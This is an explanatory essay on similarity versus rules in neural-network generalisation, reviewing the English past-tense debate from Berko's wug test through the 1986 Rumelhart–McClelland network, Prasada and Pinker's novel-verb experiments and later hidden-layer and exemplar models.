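# Do neural networks generalise beyond their training data? Similarity to known examples versus abstract rules

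## Similarity, rules and what lies beyond the training data

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Its input is a set of numbers representing, for example, the sounds of a word or the pixels of a photograph. Each unit adds up what it receives and passes on a result, and the network's output is another set of numbers, representing a past tense or the label "cat". The network learns the steps between input and output from examples, without a programmer writing them down. It is useful because it then gives sensible answers for inputs that were not among the examples. This is called generalisation, and psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about what kind of generalisation neural networks perform.

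A learner may handle a new item in two main ways. It may treat the item as it treats the most similar stored items, which is *similarity-based generalisation*. Or it may apply a *rule*, an operation that covers every member of a category, however little the member resembles known ones. Someone who knows *cling–clung* and *string–strung* and offers *splung* as the past tense of an invented verb *spling* is almost certainly using similarity. Someone who meets the verb *mosh* for the first time and says *moshed* may be applying a rule. But thousands of English verbs take *-ed*, so the speaker may instead be relying on similarity to those that sound vaguely like *mosh*. Many of the experiments on the question have odd designs because the two are hard to tell apart.

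### Training data and two senses of "new"

Training starts from more or less random connection weights. The training program shows the network an example with a known answer, measures how far off the output is, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Then it moves to the next example, and it goes round the whole collection many times. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) uses the stock illustration of cats: after enough passes the network has a general "cat" pattern, which it can apply to cats it has never met. (LLMs are large language models, networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.)

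The training examples come from a population in which some kinds of example are much more common than others. This population, including how often each kind occurs, is called the *training distribution*. Engineers normally keep some examples out of training and use them to test the network. A network that does well on these *held-out items* has done more than memorise. But if the engineers chose the items at random, they come from the same distribution as the training examples and are new only in that the network has not seen them before. Inputs are new in a stronger sense if the training distribution would never, or almost never, produce them. Correct performance on those inputs is called *out-of-distribution generalisation*.

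It is hard to say what lies outside the training data of a model trained on much of the internet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by working on a small scale. It trains a character-level model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short stories that should contain no typos because the language model GPT-4 wrote them. It then introduces a single typo into each of a chosen percentage of words. The model has seen essentially no typos in training, so any typo is out of distribution by construction. An invented verb serves the same purpose in tests of human speakers, as long as they cannot have heard its past tense before.

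Tasks can also be more or less far outside the training data. Some of the clearest measurements of this concern *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), researchers drew the training tasks from one distribution and the test tasks from another, whose centre they moved further and further away. Performance worsened with the distance. Training distributions with heavier tails, meaning more unusual tasks, reduced the decline but somewhat lowered accuracy on the ordinary tasks.

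Whether a learner can succeed beyond its training data depends on what has changed. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates tasks that lie between the ones in training from tasks that are genuinely novel, and describes a common assumption in this literature: the inputs shift, while the relation between an input and its right answer stays fixed. English past tenses roughly fit that assumption. Most speakers will expect *-ed* however peculiar a verb sounds, so there is a definite right answer for a network to produce. The assumption also fits *length generalisation*, which is success on inputs longer than any in training. Ten-digit addition follows the same procedure as three-digit addition, so a learner that has the procedure should be able to do both.

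### English verbs and the wug test

English has thousands of regular verbs (*walk–walked*) and about 180 irregular ones (*ring–rang*, *go–went*). The regular class keeps gaining new verbs, such as *fax–faxed*. The irregular class is closed, but Pinker points out in *Words and Rules* that it contains families of similar verbs, such as *string–strung*, *swing–swung*, *sting–stung* and *fling–flung*. Sound alone does not determine membership, since *stick–stuck* and *spin–spun* belong to this family without quite matching its sound pattern, while *bring* matches the pattern but becomes *brought*.

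There are two ways to count how common a pattern is, and they give very different results. *Type frequency* is the number of different words that show the pattern. About 85% of the thousand most common English verbs are regular, so *-ed* has by far the highest type frequency. *Token frequency* is the total number of times those words occur. In the million-word sample that Pinker cites, the ten most frequent verbs (*be*, *have*, *do*, *say*, *make*, *go*, *take*, *come*, *see*, *get*) are all irregular, and *be* alone occurs 39,175 times. Among the thousand verbs that occur just once, about 98% are regular. *Went* therefore appears many times in running text but only once in a word list, and there is no reason to expect networks trained on the two to generalise alike.

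The classic method for studying this comes from the psycholinguist Jean Berko's 1958 paper *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*. Berko showed children pictures of imaginary creatures and odd activities and had them complete sentences. "This is a wug," the experimenter would say of a bird-like animal. "Now there is another one. There are two of them. There are two ___." To test verbs, the experimenter described a man who "knows how to rick" and who did the same thing yesterday. A child who says *witches* may have memorised the word, but a child who says *gutches* must have some means of extending the pattern, because Berko made up *gutch*. Words of this kind, invented for an experiment so that nobody can have stored their inflected forms, are called *novel words*.

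On the easy items, 91% of children between four and seven said *wugs*, 78% said *binged* as the past tense of *bing* and 77% said *glinged* for *gling*. Berko had included those two verbs to tempt people into irregular forms, since nearly all real English verbs in *-ing* are irregular. Only one child of 86 said *bang* for *bing*. Of the twelve adults, six said *bang* or *bung* and nine said *glang* or *glung*. That is a small sample, but later experiments have also found that people tend to inflect novel verbs like the irregular verbs they resemble.

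Berko concluded that children "operate with clearly delimited morphological rules". Of the same children, 91% could produce *glasses*, but only 36% produced *tasses* from *tass*, a word that Berko patterned on *glass*. For *melted* and *motted*, the figures were 73% and 33%. Children who answered wrongly mostly repeated the word unchanged, often with great conviction, as in "one tass, two tass". Knowing a similar word was therefore not enough for them to add the ending to a new one, which is difficult for a simple account based on resemblance to explain. The errors also mean that whatever rule the children had was narrower than the adult one. Berko suggested that these children count a word as plural if it ends in an *s*-like sound, as *tass* already does.

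About nineteen English verbs, like *cut*, stay the same in the past tense, while there are only about ten verbs in *-ing*. Yet no adult treated *mot* like *cut*, while many treated *gling* like *ring* or *cling*. Berko attributes this to consistency. Almost every verb in *-ing* changes its vowel, but many verbs that end in *t* are regular (*pit–pitted*, *pat–patted*), so a final *t* is a poor guide to the past tense. The adults were influenced by the share of similar words that behave a certain way rather than the number, and that share can be very large even when the group is small.

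### Rules as operations on variables

Pinker writes the regular rule roughly as "past tense = verb stem + *d*". "Verb stem" is a variable that any verb can fill, just as any number can fill the *x* in *x* + 1. To apply the rule, you copy the stem, whatever its sounds, and attach the ending. (English pronunciation then determines whether the ending sounds as it does in *walked*, *jogged* or *patted*.) You don't need any stored verbs, only the knowledge that the word is a verb. The rule therefore applies to new verbs as reliably as adding one applies to new numbers.

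In Pinker's *dual-route account*, irregular forms are stored in an associative memory and regular forms come from the rule. Similar words in memory reinforce each other, which explains why people sometimes say *splung*. A past tense found in memory blocks the rule, so adults who know *broke* do not say *breaked*. The rule applies when neither a stored form nor a close resemblance supplies a past tense, which makes *-ed* the *default*.

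The *single-route account* holds that one associative mechanism handles both regular and irregular verbs. It goes back to a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built in 1986, which had no separate component for rules. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson defend the account by arguing that learning consists of small adjustments to connections throughout. On this view, calling someone's speech "rule-governed" describes it only approximately, because the speaker isn't using an actual rule. McClelland and Patterson also argue that a symbolic rule of the kind Pinker proposes should apply uniformly to every verb, regardless of its sound or meaning, while a network should show graded sensitivity to both.

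*Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses* (Albright and Hayes, 2003) complicates that test with a third position, which proposes many rules and no analogy. Each of these *graded rules* applies in a particular sound context and has a confidence score based on how often the rule holds there among known verbs. "Add *-ed* after *sh*", for example, would score very high. On this account, as on the single-route account, the sound of a verb affects even its regular past tense. Evidence that people are sensitive to sound therefore counts against one uniform rule, but it doesn't show whether they use rules.

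### A similarity model with numbers in it

"Treat it like the things it resembles" stays vague until someone says how much each resemblance counts. An *exemplar model* does this by storing individual examples and classifying a new item by its summed similarity to them. The best-known version is the Generalized Context Model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, set out in 1988 in a compact form. Each stored item is a point in a space of features, and the model measures the distance $d$ from the new item to each of them. Distance becomes similarity by exponential decay:

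$$s = e^{-d}$$

An identical item has similarity 1. At distance 1 similarity has dropped to about 0.37, at distance 2 to about 0.14, at distance 3 to 0.05. The probability that the new item goes into class $J$ is the summed similarity to that class, divided by the summed similarity to everything:

$$P(J) = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} N_j\, s_j}{\sum_{\text{all } k} N_k\, s_k}$$

Here $N_j$ is a weight for how often item $j$ appeared in training. The model counts types if every weight is 1 and tokens if the weights are the actual frequencies.

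Suppose a new verb lies at distance 1 from two irregular verbs and at distance 2 from three regular ones, and the model counts types. The irregulars contribute 2 × 0.368 = 0.736 and the regulars 3 × 0.135 = 0.406, so the irregular share is 0.736 / 1.142, or about 0.64. The irregulars have the larger share despite being fewer because each of them counts for 2.7 times as much as each regular. If each irregular also occurs ten times as often as each regular and the model counts tokens instead, the irregular share rises to about 0.95, even though the verbs sound the same as before.

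The second case is duller and matters more. Take a verb that resembles nothing in particular, and sits at the same distance $d$ from 95 regular verbs and 5 irregular ones. The regular share is

$$\frac{95\,e^{-d}}{95\,e^{-d} + 5\,e^{-d}} = 0.95$$

The exponentials cancel, so the answer is 0.95 whether the verb is close to all hundred or very far from all of them. For the same reason, the irregular share in the first example is still 0.64 if the new verb is five units further from every stored verb. Only relative distance affects this model's answer, so a verb's strangeness alone makes no difference.

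So a model that contains only stored verbs and a distance measure will nearly always add *-ed* to a verb unlike any it has stored, just as a default rule would. This happens because the default in English is also the majority pattern, so the use of *-ed* on odd verbs is not enough to show that people have a mental rule. Pinker grants the point and calls the large number of regular verbs a possible confound in the English evidence. If the numbers were reversed, with 5 regular verbs and 95 irregular ones, the model would give the regular pattern a share of 0.05, whereas a true default would still apply. Researchers therefore looked for languages in which the default might be a minority pattern.

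The Generalized Context Model chooses between "add *-ed*" and "change the vowel", but it does not produce the past-tense form. Attaching *-ed* to an arbitrary string of sounds requires copying the string intact, which is an operation on a variable. A network that must output the past tense sound by sound has to do this copying itself, so it can fail in ways that the Generalized Context Model cannot.

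### What counts as similar

All of this takes the distances as given, but they depend on which features the modeller uses to describe the items and how the differences are added up. If each verb is described by a single feature, the fact that it is a verb, then every distance is zero, every similarity is 1, and the model returns the overall proportion of regulars for every verb, including *gling*. If the verbs are described by their full sound pattern, local families like *cling* and *fling* influence the predictions again, even though the stored examples and the formula are the same. The claim that a learner "uses similarity" is therefore rather uninformative unless it also specifies how the learner represents the items.

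In Berko's study, 82% of children gave an acceptable plural for the invented word *heaf*, and only four of the 89 who answered said *heaf-es*. Phonetically, *f* is very close to *s*, so children who went by raw sound should have treated *heaf* like *tass*, and either left it unchanged or added the *-es* of *glasses*. Instead, they grouped *f* with the consonants that it patterns with in English. A model that uses acoustic distance would therefore predict the wrong plurals for these children. A model that uses the sound classes of English might predict the right ones, but its distance measure would already include a fair amount of abstraction.

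Taken far enough, this freedom erases the distinction between similarity and rules. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) shows that any rule can be recast as a similarity model by defining two inputs as similar if the rule gives the same output for both, and dissimilar otherwise. A procedure for computing similarity is also a kind of rule. Hahn and Chater therefore distinguish the two by how a learner matches a new item to stored knowledge. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" requires a strict match to a description more abstract than the animal at hand. Similarity allows a partial match to a stored case that is just as detailed as the new one, as when an animal is a good deal like Rex, a known dog. The same knowledge can be used in both ways. For example, "monkeys like bananas" works as a rule when you meet a monkey, and as a basis for analogy when you meet a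 gorilla.

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum treats rules and similarity as special cases of a single process, in which a learner weighs many hypotheses about how far a concept extends. The learner appears to follow a rule when one hypothesis dominates, but when many remain plausible, averaging over them produces graded judgements that look like similarity. This may well be right as an account of ideal learning, but it does not describe what a particular network does with a strange verb.

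### Behaviour and mechanism

Hahn and Chater also insist on an older distinction between following a rule and merely being describable by one. Newton's laws describe how planets move, but planets have no knowledge of those laws, whereas a motorist stops at a red light because he knows a rule. Only in the motorist's case does the rule tell us anything about the system's internal workings. They conclude that standard neural networks use neither rules nor similarity. Such a network passes activation through its weights, without comparing the input with a list of past examples or matching it against a stated rule. Similar inputs do tend to produce similar outputs, but this doesn't show that the network judges similarity, since similar rocks also make similar splashes in a pond without any such judgement.

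This strict usage suits large models less well, because they can memorise a considerable amount of their training text. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, treat this memorised material as an implicit store of exemplars. They share the underlying caution, though. Rule models and exemplar models make the same predictions on highly regular patterns, so a language model's success on these patterns is no evidence that it has a rule. They therefore studied patterns with more variation, where the two kinds of model make different predictions.

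Psychologists had met the same problem in studies of people. In 1977 Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth taught volunteers to sort descriptions of people into two clubs by age, education and marital status. Each club had an ideal member, with the typical value on all three, who never appeared in training. The volunteers classified these ideal members most confidently. Other psychologists took this, along with the volunteers' memory ratings, to mean that people store abstract characteristics as well as examples. Nosofsky fitted the Generalized Context Model to the results with a single adjustable number, and the rank correlation between its predictions and the volunteers' classification ratings was 0.95. The ideal member differs from each of its own club's most frequent members in just one respect, and from each of the other club's in at least two, so summed similarity to the training examples can explain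 the classifications without abstraction.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in the 1980s that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) gives a minimal version of the problem, using a language with exactly four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A speaker might have a rule that puts either name in either slot, or might have a list of the four sentences, which is probably more efficient for a language this small. Either would produce the same sentences, but only the rule explains why the set is complete, since a list could just as easily leave one out.

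None of this shows that networks lack rules. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports evidence that symbolic structure can arise through learning in networks that were not designed to have it, so what a given network has learned is an open question. To answer it from behaviour, an experimenter has to find inputs on which following a rule and relying on similarity to known examples give different answers. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a way to do this with small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. During training, particular tokens (the units of text that such a model reads) tended to go with particular roles in a pattern. At test time the researchers reversed the pairing. This should lead a network that had learned which token usually goes where to give the wrong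 answer, but should not affect one that had learned the rule. Networks with a small vocabulary failed the reversed test when the pairing in training had no exceptions, while networks with a larger vocabulary passed however strong the pairing had been.

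## Unfamiliar verbs: how people and the 1986 network inflected them

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a network that takes the sounds of an English verb and produces a past tense. The single-route account grew from this network. The chapter "created a fuss", according to Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), who were still unsure who had won the argument. Much of the fuss was about verbs unlike any in the network's training set, on which it often failed. For seven years nobody tested people on sufficiently strange verbs, so it was unknown whether they would fail too.

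### How the network produced a past tense

The network has 460 input units and 460 output units, and every input connects directly to every output, which makes 211,600 adjustable weights. It has no *hidden layer*, a set of units between input and output whose activity training can shape. Later networks nearly always have one, and much of the later argument is about its absence here.

In such a network, a unit is either on or off, and a set of active units has no order, so units for single sounds would represent *pit* and *tip* identically. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore split each word into overlapping triples, each made of a sound and its two neighbours. With # for the edge of a word, *came* becomes #-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-#, and the word can be rebuilt from these triples in any order. But 35 sounds yield more than 42,000 triples, and a unit for k-ay-m would help only with words that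 contain exactly that sequence. The network's units therefore stand for triples of sound *features*. For example, one unit turns on whenever a vowel has a stop consonant before it and a nasal after it, as in *came*, *pin* and *tomb*. The program also deliberately turns on many units that nearly match the word, so that similar words share more active units.

To produce a past tense, each output unit adds up the weights on its connections from the active inputs. If the total is $net$ and the unit's threshold is $\theta$, the unit comes on with probability

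$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(net - \theta)/T}}$$

where $T$ sets how large a part chance plays. During training the program compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off and should be on, the program adds 1 to its weight from every active input and lowers its threshold by 1. If the unit is on and should be off, the program does the reverse, and it leaves correct units alone. The active outputs rarely spell out a word exactly, so a separate decoding program looks for the string of sounds that fits them best.

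Rumelhart and McClelland explain the principle on a miniature network with eight inputs and eight outputs. After it has learned a single pair of patterns, each of the three active inputs sends +15 to every output that should be on and −15 to every output that should be off. The totals are +45 and −45, and with $T$ at 15 and the thresholds at zero, each output takes its correct value with probability $1/(1 + e^{-3})$, or about 0.95. The same arithmetic applies to inputs the network was not trained on. If a new input shares two of its three active units with the learned pattern, the totals drop to ±30, and each output matches the learned one with probability 0.88. With one shared unit the probability is 0.73, and with none it is 0.5, which makes the chance that all eight outputs match 1 in 256.

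Similarity works differently in the 1986 network than in Nosofsky's exemplar model. In the exemplar model, a verb equally far from everything still received the majority pattern, because distance cancelled out of the formula. In the network, distance still matters, because an output unit comes on reliably only with enough support, and an input that overlaps little with the training examples doesn't provide it.

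### New verbs, and two ways of counting the failures

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the full network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then on 420 verbs, of which 336 were regular. During the second stage, it temporarily added *-ed* to irregular verbs that it had previously got right, as children do, but after 190 rounds it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Their main aim was to reproduce this sequence. They then tested the network on 86 rarer verbs that were not in its training set.

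For 48 of the 72 unfamiliar regular verbs, the network produced the correct past tense and no other response above a fixed cut-off. For another twelve, it produced the correct form and a rival, such as *mailed* and *membled* for *mail*, or *toured* and *toureder* for *tour*. For six verbs it produced only wrong forms, such as *slept* for *slip*. For the remaining six (*jump*, *pump*, *soak*, *warm*, *trail* and *glare*), it produced nothing above the cut-off.

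Rumelhart and McClelland reported that the network produced a correct form for 60 of the 66 verbs that drew any response (91%). In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince counted a verb as a failure unless the correct form was the only response, which gave 24 failures out of 72, or a third. Both counts are accurate. The stricter one seems the better guide to what a speaker would need, though it makes *membled* look like the network's only answer for *mail* when the network also produced *mailed*.

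The network did better with irregular patterns than one might expect. It produced *clung* for *cling* and *wept* for *weep*, though it had seen neither verb in training, but it also produced *clinged* and *weeped*. Rumelhart and McClelland responded to the network's failures by pointing out that children don't apply rules perfectly either, since those in Berko's study gave regular past tenses to only 51% of her novel verbs. Pinker and Prince answered that such tests underestimate what children know. Children also outgrow this difficulty, and adults have no trouble forming the past tense of *soak*.

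### What Pinker and Prince found missing

They attribute these failures to the network's lack of the variable in Pinker's rule, which stands for "any stem". The network has only learned responses to particular sound features. If a new verb shares too few features with the training verbs, or has features that training tied to conflicting outputs, no response is strong enough to stand out from the noise. Pinker and Prince noticed that the six verbs for which the network produced no output do not resemble any productive irregular family, so competition from irregular verbs is an unlikely cause. Many of the six resemble each other (*jump*, *pump*) or another verb that the network got wrong (*trail* and *mail*, *soak* and *smoke*). This suggests that the network had not learned to add *-ed* to verbs with certain sounds.

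Pinker and Prince also objected to the way the network codes words. *Slit* and *silt* sound similar to an English speaker, but they share no triple of sounds. Changing *kill* to *killed* seems to add just one sound at the end, but in this code it replaces the triple i-l-# with two others, i-l-d and l-d-#. The code has no way to represent leaving the stem alone and adding something to it. It also makes some very unnatural patterns easy to learn. The network could learn to reverse every word, turning *pit* into *tip* and *brag* into *garb*, as readily as it could learn to repeat words, though no human language forms anything by reversal. Feature triples are less rigid than triples of whole sounds, but Pinker and Prince thought they were the wrong kind of unit altogether.

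Another problem is that the network receives only the sound of each verb. *Ring* and *wring* are therefore identical inputs, and the network must give them the same past tense however much it is trained, although people say *rang* and *wrung*.

Pinker and Prince did not dispute that learners are sensitive to how many verbs follow a pattern, or that patterns compete, but they denied that explaining this requires a network. They sketched a small rule learner that forms the rule "add *t* after *p*" from *tip–tipped* and "add *t* after *k*" from *walk–walked*. It merges these into a rule for both consonants, then uses *pace–paced* to widen that rule to all voiceless consonants (those pronounced without vibrating the vocal cords). Each rule gets stronger with every verb that fits it. They offered the sketch only as an illustration, but it looks much like the graded rules that Albright and Hayes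 later proposed in earnest.

The comparisons so far tested the network against intuitions about English speakers. Pinker and Prince believed that adults can add *-ed* to any verb, however odd. Most readers who try it will agree, but rare English verbs still share sounds with common ones, and nobody had tested this claim with verbs that don't.

### Sixty novel verbs

In 1983, the linguists Joan Bybee and Carol Moder asked people for the past tenses of nonsense verbs that resembled the irregular verbs *string*, *fling* and *cling* to varying degrees. *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* (Prasada and Pinker, 1993) reports that 44% of the participants turned *spling* into *splung*, 24% turned *shink* into *shunk* and only 7% turned *sid* into *sud*. An all-or-nothing rule cannot easily produce such a gradual decline. Bybee and Moder suggested that speakers compare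 a new verb with a prototype, roughly *s* plus more consonants, a short *i* and a final *ng*. They suspected that regular verbs might work in the same way, but noted that there were no data on this.

Prasada and Pinker tested how people inflect unfamiliar verbs. If one associative memory handles all verbs, irregular forms such as *splung* and regular forms such as *plipped* should both become less acceptable as the verb becomes less similar to known ones. If a rule handles regular verbs, only the irregular forms should become less acceptable. People might have been unable to inflect the unfamiliar verbs, since speakers sometimes lack an acceptable form even for a word they know. Most English speakers dislike both *stridden* and *strided* in "I stride, I strode, I have ___", and most Russians do not know the form that their word for "poker" takes after a number.

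An adult knows several thousand regular verbs, so it was hard to find new verbs that resembled none of them. Prasada and Pinker made up sixty one-syllable verbs, in six classes of ten. Three classes were progressively less similar to families of irregular verbs, as in *spling*, *ning* and *nist*. The other three were progressively less similar to regular verbs. *Plip* rhymes with 18 regular verbs, including *clip*, *drip* and *ship*. *Smaig* begins like no common English verb, and very few end like it. *Ploamph* is even less similar, because very few English verbs end in *mph* and English does not allow a long vowel before it. All sixty verbs contained a vowel common in irregular verbs, so that people could always give an irregular answer such as *plup*.

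People might give *ploamphed* a low rating because *ploamph* itself sounds bad, not because of the added *-ed*. Prasada and Pinker therefore had people rate the bare stem as well ("John likes to ploamph") and looked at the difference between the two ratings.

### What people did

In one experiment, 20 people rated each stem on a seven-point scale and then immediately rated a past tense, either the *-ed* form or the one with a changed vowel. In another, 22 people rated all the past tenses before they saw any stems on their own, and judged how likely each form was instead of how good it sounded. The two experiments gave much the same results. Ratings of vowel changes fell as verbs became less similar to the irregular families, though the stems sounded equally good. Ratings of *-ed* forms also fell somewhat as verbs became stranger, but ratings of the stems fell more. In the first of these experiments,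 the strangest class of *-ed* forms still averaged 4.8 out of 7.

In the production experiment, 24 people read definitions of invented words (*cleef*, for example, might mean "to slide from side to side") and filled in blanks in sentences. Prasada and Pinker mixed in invented nouns and adjectives so that people would treat the items as words, not noises. Participants supplied *-ed* 9.5 times out of ten for verbs like *plip*, 9.2 for verbs like *smaig* and 8.9 for verbs like *ploamph*. Part of this small decline may be an artefact, because a slip in copying an unfamiliar stem counted as a non-regular answer. Irregular-style answers fell more steeply, from 5.9 per ten verbs in the *spling* class to 4.6 and then 3.7 as the resemblance to real irregular verbs weakened.

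People rated their own *-ed* forms almost the same across the three classes, at 5.5, 5.2 and 5.3, but the average stem rating fell from 5.7 for the *plip* class to 4.5 and 3.8 for the stranger ones. Subtracting the stem rating therefore takes the past tense from 0.2 points worse than its stem to 1.5 points better. Prasada and Pinker suggest that the familiar ending made the strangest items look a little more like English.

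When people departed from *-ed*, their answers also differed from the network's. For the strangest verbs, about 90% of these answers followed some irregular pattern, as in *smairg–smorg*, and a few trimmed an unpronounceable cluster at the end. Nobody changed the start of a word or invented a new syllable in the middle.

### The same verbs in the network

Prasada and Pinker then ran a later implementation of the 1986 network on the same sixty verbs. They trained it for 200 rounds on 422 verbs, 341 of them regular, until it had mastered them. On the irregular-sounding novel verbs it behaved reasonably like a person, producing forms such as *preed–pred* and *frink–frunk* less often as the resemblance to irregular verbs weakened. On the other novel verbs it did badly, turning *frilg* into *freezled*, *smairf* into *sprurice* and *ploanth* into *bro*. Its score for *-ed* forms dropped to one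 in ten, even though Prasada and Pinker counted an *-ed* form that was one of several responses or had a mispronounced ending.

| Correct responses per ten verbs | Like *plip* | Like *smaig* | Like *ploamph* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, asked for a past tense | 9.5 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Network trained on regular and irregular verbs | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Network trained on regular verbs only | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Network trained to repeat the stem | 9 | 9 | 10 |

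Prasada and Pinker ran controls to test other explanations for the network's collapse. One tested whether the decoder could spell out a word like *ploamphed*. When they gave the network the sixty *-ed* forms as both input and target, it reproduced 59 of them correctly, so the output side was capable of the task. Another tested whether strange stems caused errors whatever the task. A network that had learned only to repeat its training verbs repeated the novel ones almost without error, and did slightly better on *ploamph* than on *plip*. People, by contrast, dislike a stem like *ploamph* but have no further trouble inflecting it.

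Competition from irregular verbs such as *sing–sang* was another possible cause of the failures. When the network was trained without irregular verbs, its score in the middle class rose from 4 to 6, so competition caused some of the errors there. In the strangest class, the score rose only from 1 to 2, so competition does not explain most of the failure on verbs like *ploamph*.

Repeating a stem generalised to unfamiliar verbs and adding *-ed* did not, although both tasks are regular if there are no exceptions. In the repetition task, each input unit has a matching output unit. The network can reproduce any new combination of familiar features just by strengthening the connections between matching units, without learning anything about words or combinations. Adding *-ed* disrupts this matching at the end of the stem. The *f* sound ends the word in *ploamph* but is followed by a *t* in *ploamphed*,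 so the network must switch on a different set of triples in the part of the word where *ploamph* is strangest. The network must also choose between the three pronunciations of the ending, and that choice depends on combinations of features that may be unfamiliar in a strange verb.

Prasada and Pinker give both reasons themselves. The one about the edge of the word is specific to this way of coding sounds, so some of the drop from 7 to 1 may be due to the feature triples and be little evidence about networks.

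### Does the result show that people use a rule?

The argument from these numbers to a mental rule relies partly on a null result. Prasada and Pinker found no reliable effect of similarity on people's use of *-ed*, but that is only weak evidence that there is none. The decline from 9.5 to 8.9 is in the direction expected if similarity mattered. Their statistical test across verbs implies that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten, so the decline is not convincing evidence of an effect either.

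The correction for ugly stems removes whatever the stem ratings can explain, including most of any real similarity effect. Verbs sound odd to English speakers largely because they are unlike English words, so the stem ratings and the distance from known verbs measure nearly the same thing. In the first rating experiment, a verb's class accounts for about 83% of the variation in the thirty regular-type stems' ratings (calculated from the published test statistic). Prasada and Pinker acknowledge the problem in a footnote and suggest using verbs that sound perfectly normal but resemble few regular verbs. Later experiments with ordinary-sounding novel verbs found that similarity affects regular past tenses.

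That only partly undoes the result. Prasada and Pinker distinguish a strict version of their theory, in which memory never helps with regular verbs, from a milder one, in which speakers may store some regular forms and get a little help from them. Even the milder version rules out outright failure on a strange verb. The contrast between 8.9 and 1 is evidence that people do not fail this way, and it would remain so if similarity had a modest effect. It is strong evidence against this network as a model of an adult speaker. By itself, it is not evidence against every learner that lacks a rule, because the 1986 network had particular weaknesses that other such learners may not share.

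One possible explanation is the network's small vocabulary. It had seen 341 regular verbs, whereas an adult knows thousands. Prasada and Pinker doubt that more would have helped, because adding real English verbs would not give the network examples similar to *ploamph*, which breaks English sound patterns. They also point to children, whose vocabularies are closer in size to the network's. Abe, a boy whose speech was recorded extensively, produced *eat lunched*, *borned* and *poonked*. In the speech of 19 children, errors such as *drinked* were no more common for irregular verbs that resemble many regular verbs in their parents' speech than for other irregular verbs. This evidence is suggestive, but the comparison with the network is loose because nobody had tested the children on anything like *ploamph*.

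### Adding a hidden layer

McClelland himself blamed the missing hidden layer. Without one, the modeller's choice of code fixes how much two words overlap. A network with hidden units can learn its own intermediate code, which may treat *plip* and *ploamph* as similar when adding *-ed*, however different they sound.

Prasada and Pinker accept the principle and use it to strengthen their objection. If all the inputs fed into one hidden unit, and that unit switched on the ending, *-ed* would generalise perfectly to any input. But the network must also reproduce the stem, which requires it to keep every sound distinct. Irregular verbs add a further requirement, because *bring*, *spring* and *string* sound alike but have different past tenses. The same hidden units must meet all these requirements, and Prasada and Pinker expect the result to be a poor compromise. They think separate modules would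 be more successful.

They had some evidence, because a network that Egedi and Sproat built in 1991, with a hidden layer and a more realistic sound code, got only 62% of new regular verbs right. About a quarter came out badly distorted, such as *wink–wok* and *yield–rilt*, so feature triples cannot be the whole explanation for *membled*. In the same year, MacWhinney and Leinbach avoided distortions by connecting each input unit directly to the matching output unit. Prasada and Pinker replied that this builds in the copying half of the rule. Their objection has some merit, because giving a network the ability to copy does not show that networks can learn to copy.

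The network in *Rules or Connections?* (Daugherty and Seidenberg, 1992) had no such wiring. It had 200 hidden units and a fixed set of slots for the consonants and vowels of a one-syllable word, lined up on the vowel so that *black* and *back* have the same code from the vowel onwards. It was trained on 309 regular and 104 irregular verbs, and learned all of the regular ones but only about 84% of the irregular ones. It then produced correct past tenses for 84 of 112 new regular verbs, which is still only three-quarters, but its errors were of a different kind. A tired speaker might make either of the two most frequent ones: leaving the verb unchanged (*peek*) or borrowing an irregular pattern from a similar verb (*seep–sept*, *writhe–wrothe*).

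Daugherty and Seidenberg traced many of the errors to an excess of irregular verbs in training. These made up 25% of the verbs and 65% of the presentations, against 5% and 22% in a large sample of English. When they varied the number of irregular verbs and kept the regular ones constant, more irregular verbs led to more errors on new verbs with irregular neighbours but hardly affected the rest. The network also handled regular verbs with irregular neighbours, such as *bake* beside *take–took*, less well than regular verbs without them. In an earlier study, college students were also slower to respond to regular verbs with irregular neighbours. Daugherty and Seidenberg take this as evidence against a separate rule, though a defender of the rule could argue that half-remembered forms like *took* interfere before the rule applies.

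However, their test does not answer the objection about *ploamph*. The 112 verbs were real English words, chosen because they were rare. They were new to the network but came from much the same population as its training verbs, so they are comparable to *plip* and perhaps to verbs slightly less similar to known ones. No one disputed that networks could inflect new verbs of this sort. Prasada and Pinker likewise complain that another hidden-layer network, by Plunkett and Marchman, reached 90% on new verbs drawn from the same small artificial vocabulary as its training verbs.

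In *Default Generalisation in Connectionist Networks* (1995), Hare, Elman and Daugherty argued that the inability to learn a default is a limitation of two-layer networks, not of networks in general. They argued that a network with a hidden layer can treat one pattern as the default even when that pattern is not the most common. This weakens any argument that generalises from the 1986 network to all neural networks. It leaves open how accurately a network will reproduce an arbitrary strange stem, which is a separate ability from selecting the right ending.

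### Stored examples without a network

The linguist David Eddington separated these two abilities in 2000 by running exemplar models on Prasada and Pinker's novel verbs. The models compare each novel verb with stored English verbs and assign it a past-tense pattern based on that comparison. They too favoured *-ed* for the strange verbs, although they had no rule and no separate route for regular forms.

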